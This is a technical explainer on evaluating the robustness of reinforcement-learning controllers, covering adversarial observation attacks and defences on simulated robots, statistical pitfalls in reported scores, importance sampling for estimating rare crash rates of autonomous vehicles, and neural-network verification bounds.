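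Andam and colleagues report using about 1,382 CPU-hours per method and robot, two-thirds of it for PA-AD. A 64-core computer could do that in less than a day, but the simulator for these robots is fast. Each SA-RL or PA-AD adversary trains for two million steps, which would be 22 hours of flight for the aircraft controller. Training all 1,896 of these adversaries would take almost five years of simulated flight, so a team whose simulator runs no faster than real time would have to search more selectively.

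The table gives the return without attack, followed by the lowest return under any of the three attacks at the standard budgets:

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR-RL alone | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
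| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Controllers trained with Radial lost less than 1 per cent of their return on HalfCheetah but three-quarters of it on Hopper. Those trained with SA-Reg lost 23 per cent on HalfCheetah and 93 per cent on Walker2d. The choice of training method is therefore poor evidence that a new controller is robust.

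Adding the SA-Reg penalty greatly improved WocaR-RL's return under attack on two of the three robots, but it reduced the return without attack by 16 per cent on HalfCheetah and 25 per cent on Walker2d. To explain the improvement, Andam and colleagues prove that the loss of return under attack is at most the sum of two terms. WocaR-RL's objective reduces one term, and the SA-Reg penalty reduces the other, which grows with the change in action probabilities. The constants in these bounds are very large, so the proof makes the improvement plausible but does not guarantee it. The team also corrected a small error in the 2020 proof behind SA-Reg. The correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward when the discount factor is 0.99.

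The choice of attack mattered too. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA controller earned 4,701 points against the strongest SA-RL adversary and 3,737 against the strongest PA-AD adversary, but only 1,624 against Robust SARSA. For RaC-Mono, one of the team's own methods, PA-AD did the most damage on Walker2d, reducing its score to 1,603 points, compared with 2,667 under Robust SARSA.

### How far to trust these scores

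The researchers who ran these tests were also proposing rival methods. In the Advis paper, Advis was the most robust method on all three robots, but the team tested the other methods without the SA-Reg penalty, which earlier work had often added to them. With the penalty, WocaR-RL scored higher than Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but lower on Hopper.

The collapse to a score of −89 may also reflect only a reduced version of WocaR-RL. The Advis paper says the complete method includes a weighted form of SA-Reg, a penalty that the version tested alone appears to have lacked.

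The choice of controllers adds another bias. The team trained controllers with many settings and dropped those with poor returns when undisturbed. They screened the rest against 20 adversaries in one paper and 40 in the other, ran the full set of attacks on those that remained, and reported the best. The best score is usually due partly to luck, so it tends to be too high.

The results for RaC-SA, another of the team's methods, show how much the choice can matter. RaC-SA has a setting for how much loss of return to tolerate during training. On HalfCheetah under Robust SARSA, it scored 4,476 with a tolerance of 10 per cent, 4,435 with 20 per cent and 4,802 with 50 per cent, and the main results include the 50 per cent score. On Walker2d, it scored only 1,679 with a tolerance of 50 per cent, and the main results include its score of 4,858 with 10 per cent. Someone training a new controller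 would not know in advance which tolerance to use.

Every method in the comparison benefited from this selection, though not equally. The team searched at most 72 combinations of settings for SA-Reg, 135 for Advis and 324 for WocaR-RL. WocaR-RL still had the lowest score on every robot, so the number of attempts does not explain the whole ranking. A tester can remove this bias from a single controller's score by choosing the controller first and then training new adversaries against it with fresh random seeds.

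These doubts apply mainly to the controllers that did well. The SA-Reg controller for Walker2d fell to 401 points, and selection in its favour cannot explain such a low score.

### Averages that leave out the crashes

In both papers, each adversary's score is the *interquartile mean* of the returns from 1,000 runs, which is the average after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. This suits comparisons of training methods because a few extreme runs can't decide the result, but in a safety test those extreme runs may be the accidents.

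Two hypothetical controllers, each attacked in ten runs, show the difference. Controller A has returns of 200, 4,700, 4,800 (six times), 4,900 and 5,000. The run with a return of 200 ended in a crash. Controller B has returns of 4,000, 4,100, 4,200 (six times), 4,300 and 4,400.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 4,800 | 4,200 |
| Mean | 4,360 | 4,200 |
| CVaR, worst 20% of runs | 2,450 | 4,050 |
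| Minimum | 200 | 4,000 |

The interquartile mean and the ordinary mean are both higher for the controller that crashed. The interquartile mean would still be 4,800 if the reward for the crashed run had been −10,000. With 1,000 runs, almost 250 could end in crashes and barely change the interquartile mean.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst results. If $G_{(1)}\le G_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the returns of $N$ runs in ascending order, the CVaR for the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

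$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N}G_{(i)}$$

The minimum is the strictest summary, but it depends on a single run and tends to fall as the tester adds more runs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst runs, is steadier, but the worst 1 per cent of 1,000 runs is still only ten runs. If a claim involves a physical limit, the tester should calculate either figure from the safety margin.

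Some published scores may hide crashes in this way. Andam and colleagues report an interquartile mean of 4,849 for their RaC-Radial method on Walker2d under Robust SARSA, with a standard deviation of 2,002. If a quarter of the runs had ended in early falls and scored 250, and the rest had scored 4,850, the interquartile mean would be 4,850 and the standard deviation about 1,990. Other patterns of returns could produce the same two figures, so they do not prove that the robot fell this often. The team's software saves the return of every run, so anyone who repeats the test can check for early falls.

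Andam and colleagues recommend CVaR, but they apply it to adversaries rather than runs. They calculate an interquartile mean for each adversary and then average the lowest of these scores. This addresses a real weakness of taking the mean or median over all attacks. In one comparison of five controllers under 432 PA-AD attacks, both measures favoured a controller with catastrophic results over one that had none. But the interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of each adversary's runs, so a rare crash doesn't affect the CVaR.

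CVaR over adversaries also depends on how many weak adversaries the tester includes. Suppose 10 adversaries out of 100 reduce the return to 500 and the other 90 leave it at 4,500. The CVaR for the worst 10 per cent is 500. If the tester adds 900 more weak adversaries, the CVaR rises to 4,100, although the controller has not changed. The choice of fraction can also reverse a ranking. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg over the worst 2 per cent of adversaries or fewer, but worse over larger fractions.

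For an "always" claim, the tester should therefore take the strongest adversary and look at the worst runs under it. Choosing the adversary with the lowest average score exaggerates the damage slightly, because the scores are noisy. If the returns of individual runs have a standard deviation of 500, the average of 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 16. The lowest average among 776 equally strong adversaries would then be about 50 points too low by chance. Running the chosen adversary again with fresh seeds removes this error.

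### Defences that did more harm than the attacks

A defence can also be added to a finished controller, such as a filter that cleans the readings before the network receives them. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested defences of this kind on six controllers for two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. They describe 192 combinations of controller, attack and defence, including some with no attack or no defence, and publish scores for 126 of them.

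They ran each combination at five budgets from 0 to 0.05 and calculated the area under the curve of return against budget. Dividing this by the figure for the same controller without attack or defence gives a score of 1 for normal performance. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and JSMA, a gradient attack that changes only the most influential readings. These are some of the results:

| | No defence | Average of three readings | Attack detector |
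|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN, under FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
| Landing, SAC, under PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| Driving, SAC, under PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.170 |

SAC is an algorithm for training controllers that give continuous commands. On the motorway, attacks did not lower the SAC controller's score, but the score fell by nearly half when the defence averaged the last three readings. That average is one step out of date, which may explain some of the loss.

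The detector replaces any reading it flags as suspicious with the last one it accepted, so after several alarms in a row the controller acts on old information. For the DQN lander, the detector's scores under the three attacks were almost identical, between −2.018 and −2.027. This suggests that the detector caused most of the damage. Testers should therefore also run every defence without an attack.

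Averaging was the most successful defence for the lander, but the attacks did not test it properly. The software calculates the attack's errors from the network alone and applies the filter afterwards. An adversary that knew about the filter could repeat the same error three times in a row, and the average would contain the full error. Mohan and colleagues also used only gradient attacks aimed at the current action. The good scores are therefore weak evidence of robustness. The harm done by the defences does not depend on how strong the attacks were.

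### Attacks that take the defence into account

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against both attacks that ignored the defence and attacks designed to get through it. The controllers work from camera images and contain a *world model*, a network that keeps a compact summary of the situation, updates it with every image, and predicts how it will change. The team tested four versions of one such design, Dreamer, on 20 simulated tasks that included robotic manipulation, balancing and walking.

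A world model gives an attacker more targets. The team altered the images with one-step and ten-step gradient attacks, which had five different aims:

- to change the action probabilities,
- to make the actions more random,
- to lower the critic's estimate of future return,
- to push the internal summary away from its correct value,
- to make the summary inferred from the image disagree with the model's prediction.

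Attacks on the estimated return, the summary or the prediction could do as much damage as attacks on the actions, so a test that targets only the action may miss serious weaknesses. Early or frequent disturbances were especially harmful, which fits the design because a false summary can persist after the images return to normal.

To measure a defence, the team calculated the share of the lost return that it restores:

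$$\text{recovery}=\frac{R_{\text{defended}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}$$

Suppose a controller earns a return of 900 without attack, 300 under attack, and 750 under attack with a filter. The recovery, or the share of the lost return that the filter restores, is 0.75. If an adaptive attack then reduces the defended return to 390, the recovery falls to 0.15. The difference of 0.6, which the team calls the *adaptive gap*, is the part of the apparent protection that depended on the attacker not knowing about the filter.

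Some defences hide the gradient that attacks use. Image compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves a rounded number the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A simple gradient attack then fails even if the controller is no more robust than before. An adaptive attack replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when it calculates the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

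Zhang and colleagues tested compression, smoothing and added noise, and found that such defences restored only a limited part of the return under adaptive attacks. They did not use learned adversaries, which might have reduced the recovery further. SA-RL, for example, could train an adversary against the controller and its filter together.

### Warning signs of a weak attack

The easiest check is to increase the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so the true worst-case return cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ increases. If the measured return rises by more than the sampling error, the search at the larger budget failed to find the strongest attack.

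Andam and colleagues ran this check with Robust SARSA on three training methods. On Walker2d, the SA-Reg controller's return fell from 803 to 410 to 107 as the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.075 to 0.1. On HalfCheetah, Radial's return was almost constant, at 4,035, 4,036 and 4,028 for budgets of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.15. A flat curve is a reason to keep raising the budget until the controller fails, although the controller may really be that insensitive. If it still performs well when the attack can change the readings to almost anything, either the attack is broken or the controller hardly uses its readings.

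One of the motorway controllers, trained with PPO, may be an example. It scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, with each defence and with none, even though some of those defences badly disrupted the SAC controller. Mohan and colleagues describe the motorway task as largely robust to attack, but a policy that chose the same action almost regardless of what it observed would produce the same scores.

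A second sign of a weak attack is that it does less damage than a simpler one. A learned adversary with the same information and budget as FGSM could have chosen the same errors, so if it does less damage, its training has failed. PGD should also do at least as much damage as FGSM, yet the DQN lander scored 0.848 under PGD and 0.793 under FGSM.

The step size may be the reason. By default, RoAd-RL's PGD attack takes ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, so a reading reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If the gradient changes sign after six steps, the reading ends $0.6\varepsilon-0.4\varepsilon=0.2\varepsilon$ from its original value, while FGSM always uses the full $\varepsilon$. Larger steps and several random starting points usually help. The tester should still report the lowest result from all the attacks, including the simple ones.

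The tester also needs to know when to stop searching. One approach is to record the worst result so far after each new adversary and stop when it no longer gets worse. If any of the strongest 5 per cent of settings would be good enough, $n$ randomly chosen settings include at least one of them with probability $1-0.95^n$. This probability is 51 per cent for 14 settings, 79 per cent for 30 and 94 per cent for 56.

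Andam and colleagues compared random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings with their full grid of 144, using Robust SARSA attacks on PA-ATLA controllers. None found a stronger attack than the grid did, but the larger searches came closer. A worst result that is still falling when the search ends is a clear warning that the search may have missed stronger attacks. One that has levelled off is more reassuring, although it shows only that this kind of attack gets no stronger with these settings.

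Testers should also run the same attacks on a controller they know to be weak, such as one trained without any defence. If the attacks cannot make that controller fail, withstanding them is not evidence that the defended controller is robust. This check can also reveal programming errors. For example, the attack that searches for the largest change in action needs random noise to get started. Andam and colleagues found that the original SA-Reg software added this noise incorrectly during training, so the search hardly moved early on, when the budget was small. Most later software in the field built on that code and inherited the error. In a test, a search that hardly moves would make any controller look robust.

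Finally, a test report should list the random seeds, the range of settings and the runs that failed. For example, Andam and colleagues state that they left out a defence called ACoE because it had not learned the task after two million steps. The report should also say how many adversaries failed. If 600 of 776 settings produced adversaries that did less damage than random noise, the controller was really tested against only 176, and reporting only the total makes the test look more than four times as thorough as it was.

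## Estimating how often the controller will fail

When an adversary makes a controller fail, the test shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in service, because the adversary chooses conditions by how much harm they do, however rare they are. In the one-variable loop, an adversary would find the same failure whether sensor errors are independent or one sensor in 1,000 always reads 0.1 too low. Independent errors break the limit in only about three steps in a million, while the faulty sensors make one controller in 1,000 fail almost at once.

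*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source self-driving system, Autoware.Universe, in staged encounters and in continuous simulated traffic. In the staged encounters, where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane, the simulated car crashed in 71 per cent of runs. In continuous traffic, it crashed an estimated three times per 1,000 miles. The 71 per cent applies only once such an encounter has begun, and the team deliberately included many of the harder versions.

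To estimate a rate, the tester needs a probability distribution $P$ over the conditions the controller will meet. If $c(x)$ is 1 when a run in conditions $x$ ends in failure and 0 when it does not, the failure rate is

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[c(x)]$$

The average failure rate includes every kind of failure. A search for failures may miss most kinds because it tends to converge on one, such as the most likely or the most severe, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

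### How much a clean record proves

The simplest method is to draw conditions from $P$, run the controller $n$ times and count the failures. Suppose there are none. A controller with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest $p$ that is still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

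$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the tester can therefore claim only that the controller fails in fewer than 3 runs in 10,000. Showing that it fails in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. For the aircraft's 120-second flights, that is 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, of simulated flying.

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. The same question applies to a simulator, which may miss a brief excursion if, for example, it records the path error only once a second.

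A controller that only just meets the claim will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing three million runs without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it needs a true failure rate of about one in 28 million.

If one failure occurs, the 95 per cent bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so a claim of one in a million would need 4.7 million runs. But the tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. If the tester plans three million runs but extends the test to 4.7 million after seeing one failure, a controller with a true failure rate of one in a million gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. If engineers repair the controller after the failure, the count restarts from zero.

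The rule also works for a mixed claim, in which an adversary chooses the sensor errors and the wind is random. The tester trains the adversary, freezes it, and runs the controller against it in fresh random winds. The resulting bound holds only for that adversary.

### Sampling the dangerous condition more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by drawing conditions from another distribution, $Q$, in which dangerous conditions are more common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much more or less likely its conditions are in service than in the test:

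$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,c(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose severe icing affects one flight in 10,000 and makes the controller fail one time in ten, and the controller never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is one in 100,000. A thousand ordinary runs would almost certainly show no failure.

The tester instead simulates icing in half of the 1,000 runs. About 50 of those 500 runs end in failure. Icing is far more common in the test than in service, so each failure gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. The estimate is

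$$\hat p=\frac{50\times 0.0002}{1{,}000}=0.00001$$

which is the true rate. Chance typically moves the number of failures by about 7 either way, so the estimate has a standard error of 14 per cent. Plain simulation would need about 5.3 million runs to be as precise.

### The failure nobody thought to sample

If the controller also fails on one ordinary flight in 20,000, for a reason unrelated to ice, the true failure rate is six in 100,000. The test contains only 500 ordinary runs, so there is a 97.5 per cent chance that none of them shows this failure. The tester would then report one in 100,000, give or take 14 per cent, which is a sixth of the true rate.

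In the remaining 2.5 per cent of tests, an ordinary run does fail. Its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in 100,000, more than 30 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many repetitions of the test would be correct. But a tester usually runs the test once, and will most likely get an estimate that is too low and looks precise.

The 500 ordinary runs, all without a failure, support only the usual upper bound of $3/500$ on the failure rate, or six in 1,000. A careful tester would therefore report a rate of one in 100,000 for icing and state that failures from all other causes could occur in up to six flights in 1,000. Reducing the second figure to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 ordinary runs without a failure, as many as plain simulation needs, because importance sampling saves runs only on the dangers that the tester has singled out.

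The result is worse if $Q$ leaves out some conditions completely, because failures there can never appear in the test and the estimate is too low even on average. One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from $P$ itself, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls a *defensive mixture*. If the share is 10 per cent, no weight can exceed 10, so a single surprising failure distorts the estimate less. But a rare failure may still not appear in the sample.

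### Learning from earlier, weaker versions

In the icing example, the tester knew which condition was dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find dangerous conditions. The network takes a starting condition $x$ and predicts the probability $f(x)$ that the controller will fail from there.

A good controller provides few failures from which a predictor can learn. One controller trained by Uesato and colleagues failed only about once in 110,000 runs, after about 300,000 training runs. Earlier versions had failed much more often, and the training records showed where. The researchers trained the predictor on those records, leaving out the earliest part of training, when failures were very frequent. They also gave the predictor the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the controller's actions, so it could learn how the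 risk changed as the controller improved.

The method was tested on two simulated tasks, each with a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. In the first, the controller steered a car round a racetrack, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The starting condition was the shape of the track. In the second, the controller had to keep a humanoid robot standing from a given starting pose, and it failed if the robot's head dropped below 0.7 m.

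To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, runs the controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the controller fails. To estimate the failure rate, it draws conditions from $P$ and tests each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, the square root of its predicted risk. A pose with a predicted risk of 1 in 100 is ten times as likely to be tested as one with a risk of 1 in 10,000, but a failure from it counts a tenth as much. Uesato and colleagues prove that using the square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. If the predictions are wrong, the estimate stays unbiased as long as $f$ is never zero where failures can occur, but it may become much less precise.

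| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five controllers per task. The rate figures are the numbers of runs needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. Random testing took about 77 hours to find a humanoid failure. Using the predictor was 61 times faster, including the time to train it.

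The predictor reduced the number of runs needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,100, but it reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The reduction is smaller because estimating the rate requires sampling all the regions where the controller fails, including those with a low predicted risk, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

The method relies on old and new versions of the controller failing in related ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the final controller's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Changes in how a controller fails mattered in one of their comparisons, where they reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This found no failures for one humanoid controller, because the controller had learned to handle those particular poses but still failed from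 others. The predictor did better because it could generalise to similar poses.

Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because both simulators were fast enough to measure the true failure rates directly, using 5 million plain runs of the driving task and 20 million of the humanoid task. A tester who uses importance sampling because they can't do that many runs can't check their estimates this way. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain simulation alongside the predictor, and using the plain estimate if the plain runs find at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but it doesn't protect against failures too rare for the plain runs to find.

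### Traffic that learns when to cause a crash

Uesato and colleagues chose only the starting conditions, so each run had a single weight. If the test also changes what happens during a run, the weight is a product over all the steps:

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{P(x_t\mid s_t)}{Q(x_t\mid s_t)}$$

Like the weights in Advis, this product can become useless over many steps. Suppose the tester shifts the average gust by only 0.1 standard deviations at each of the 3,000 steps in a 120-second flight. The weights still average 1, but their squares average $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Almost every run has a weight close to zero, and the average depends on a few enormous weights that the test will probably never produce.

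Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, kept the product of importance weights under control by altering normal traffic as little as possible. They built a traffic simulator from large records of real driving in Michigan. Every 0.1 seconds, it gives the probability that each surrounding car will change lanes and the probability that it will choose each of 31 accelerations. A trained network controls only how likely the most dangerous nearby car is to make a harmful manoeuvre. That car still drives normally most of the time, and all the others always do.

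The network learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reducing the variance of the crash-rate estimate. Ordinary training failed in a related task because almost all the data came from moments when no manoeuvre could affect safety. The team's method, *dense* reinforcement learning, discards those moments and joins the critical ones together. In the basic motorway test, it discarded 99.78 per cent of the steps.

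In that test, a simulated car drove 400 m on a two-lane motorway and crashed in 1.58 of every ten million runs in normal traffic. The team wanted an estimate within 30 per cent of the true rate at 90 per cent confidence, which requires about 30 crashes, or 190 million runs in normal traffic. With the trained traffic, reaching that precision took an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated roundabout and about 940-fold for 25 km trips. To check the method, the team also ran 234 million tests in normal traffic, and the weighted crash rates agreed with those results within the precision of the test.

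An early version of the method underestimated the crash rate, as the icing example would suggest. The network learned from data collected with its own current strategy, so if that strategy never included a manoeuvre that would cause a crash, the data never included that crash. The reward made this worse because every recorded crash lowered it, so the network could increase its reward by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate. Feng and colleagues solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed strategy that made a harmful manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

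Feng and colleagues then tested a real car running Autoware on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Their accelerated method reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million for plain testing, about 100,000 times as many. But even the accelerated method would have needed around 10,000 laps with the realistic traffic model, so the team used a simplified one. The track results show that the method works with a physical car, but they don't estimate that car's crash rate in real traffic. The simulator also sent the positions of the virtual cars directly to Autoware, so the cameras did not have to detect them. The team varied only the traffic and the shape of the road, not conditions such as weather.

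In this study, reinforcement learning controlled the traffic, and the car under test used conventional planning software. The method doesn't require access to the controller's internals, so a tester could also apply it to a learned controller. However, the results are not evidence of how often learned controllers fail.

### What later work has added

The same research group has since moved from short motorway runs to complete urban routes. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware.Universe, about 2,000 times the human rate. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles from about 3,500 laps, about 1,000 times the human rate. More than half of the change in the ratio comes from the human benchmark, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, so the lower ratio does not mean that the software had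 become twice as safe.

The tester hardly needs importance sampling at such a high crash rate, because about 10,000 miles of plain simulation would produce 30 crashes. The method becomes valuable for a car as safe as a human driver, where getting 30 crashes would take about 10 million miles.

Liu and colleagues also checked the assumed distribution. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to Michigan's actual rate of 3.00, and the mix of crash types was also similar. This is better support than most studies offer for their choice of $P$, but it does not show that the simulated drivers respond realistically when an automated car stops for no apparent reason, as Autoware sometimes did.

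Other researchers have worked on the problem of missed failures. Delecki and colleagues train a network that looks at the current state and chooses the distribution of the next disturbance. They fit it by minimising

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{fail}}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{fail}}(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

where $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the distribution of runs that end in failure. This quantity becomes very large if $Q$ is close to zero anywhere that failures occur, so the training favours covering all of them over concentrating on one. In a test with an inverted pendulum, which can fall to either side, 200 plain runs showed no falls, while the trained sampler produced falls in both directions. The team reports more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four simulated systems. However, the training has to approximate $P_{\text{fail}}$ from runs it has already made, so it can still miss a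 type of failure that none of them came near. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates from a related method become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions.

*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) takes a different approach and continues to draw conditions from $P$. In its simplest form, the method trains a classifier $g(x)$ to predict failures, calculates its average over millions of conditions without running the simulator, and then uses $n$ simulator runs to correct its mistakes:

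$$\hat p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[g(x)]+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[c(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr]$$

The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the classifier is, and a good classifier makes it much more precise. But if the classifier misses a kind of failure that occurs once in 20,000 runs, 1,000 simulator runs will probably miss it too.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval for the failure rate accounts for the sampling error from a limited number of runs, but it assumes that the simulator and the distribution $P$ are correct.

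In the icing example, the estimate is proportional to the assumed frequency of icing. If the figure of one flight in 10,000 comes from a single case in 10,000 recorded flights, its 95 per cent interval runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. This uncertainty is far larger than the 14 per cent from the simulation, and more simulated flights would not reduce it. The tester can, however, recalculate the failure rate for a different icing frequency without new runs. If icing affects one flight in 2,000, each of the 50 failures gets a weight of 0.001, and the estimated rate rises to five in 100,000. A good report gives the rate for several plausible distributions.

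Simulator errors can make the estimated failure rate too high or too low, and the estimate leaves out any failure the simulator cannot represent. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding vehicles, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by a camera or radar failing to detect one. Suppose a controller fails once in a million simulated runs, but the real system also has a sensor fault that causes a failure once in 100,000 runs. The real failure rate is then 11 times the estimate, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

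The estimate also applies to only one trained network. The five driving controllers that Uesato and colleagues tested were trained for the same task, but their failure rates ranged from about one in 200 runs to about one in 2,700. Failure rates also varied among 50 versions of a humanoid controller saved during a single training run. The rate did not fall steadily, so the last version was not the safest. Plain simulation could not identify the safest version because 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end of the test. Using the predictor, the team chose a version that failed less than a third as often as the one selected by plain simulation.

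To claim that a training method reliably produces safe controllers, a developer has to train several and estimate the failure rate of each. If only five are trained, and all five meet the required rate, this is still weak evidence that the next one will. The exact zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence is $1-0.05^{1/5}=0.45$, so up to 45 per cent of networks trained this way could still fail to meet the required rate.

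## Proving bounds that hold for every permitted disturbance

However many adversaries a tester tries, the controller might still fail against the next one. A proof covers all of them at once. It establishes a *certified bound*, a level below which performance cannot fall under any disturbance in the stated set. Attacks limit the true worst case from the other side. If $\underline{J}$ is the certified bound on the return and $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$ are the adversaries tried, then

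$$\underline{J}\ \le\ \min_{\nu}J(\nu)\ \le\ \min_{i\le n}J(\nu_i)$$

Suppose the strongest attack found reduces the return to 3,000 and a proof guarantees at least 1,200. The proof then shows that the return always stays above 1,000, and the attack shows that it doesn't always stay above 3,500. To settle whether it always stays above 2,000, the tester needs a stronger attack or a tighter bound.

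### Bounding the output of a network

Consider a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units. Each unit applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

If a sensor error can put $x$ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, both units stay positive and the output is always $x+(1-x)=1$.

*Interval bound propagation* calculates the range of each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Both hidden units range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the method returns 0.8 to 1.2 for their sum. This range is valid because it contains the true output, but it is too wide. An output of 0.8 would require $x$ to be 0.4 in one unit and 0.6 in the other at the same time.

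Splitting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. The method returns $1\pm w$ for an input range of width $w$, so splitting a range of width 0.2 into halves gives bounds of 0.9 to 1.1, and splitting it into 20 pieces gives 0.99 to 1.01. But for a controller with 30 readings, each split into 20 pieces, the method would have to check about $10^{39}$ combinations.

A *linear relaxation* instead carries a formula in $x$ through the network. Here the units are $x$ and $1-x$, and their sum is exactly 1. The difficulty comes at the bend in the ReLU function. If a unit's input $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the method encloses the unit's output between two straight lines:

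$$\alpha z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

An early method called Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope. CROWN, which followed it, can choose the lower slope $\alpha$ separately. In the small network with $x$ between −1 and 1, the true output ranges from 1 to 2. Interval bounds give 0 to 3, equal slopes give 0.5 to 2, and $\alpha=1$ gives the exact range.

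Tighter bounds need more computation. Intervals require only two numbers per unit, while a linear relaxation tracks how each unit depends on every input. Optimising the slopes means repeating the calculation many times. Finding the exact range is an NP-complete problem, so the time required can grow exponentially with network size. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts with linear bounds and splits only the regions where they are inconclusive, processing up to tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" result does not mean that the controller is unsafe, because the bounds may have been too loose.

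### Checking single decisions

The classic verification case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the system's large table of instructions. Each network has 300 hidden units, takes five readings and scores five possible instructions. In 2017, researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. One was that, within stated ranges of distance and speed, a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The networks did not learn by deep reinforcement learning, and the proofs covered single instructions rather than whole encounters.

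In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied verification to networks trained by reinforcement learning, to find how much of the input space was unsafe as well as whether any of it was. Their tool, ProVe, propagates intervals through the network and splits any region where the result is unclear. It stops when it can label every piece safe or unsafe, or when the pieces become very small. They call the unsafe share of the input space the *adversarial rate*.

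In the simpler task, an agent crosses a grid of cells towards a target, with sensors that report obstacles in four directions. A move always takes the agent to the intended cell, so the agent collides only if the network chooses a direction in which a sensor reports an obstacle. Proving that every decision is safe therefore proves that every run is safe.

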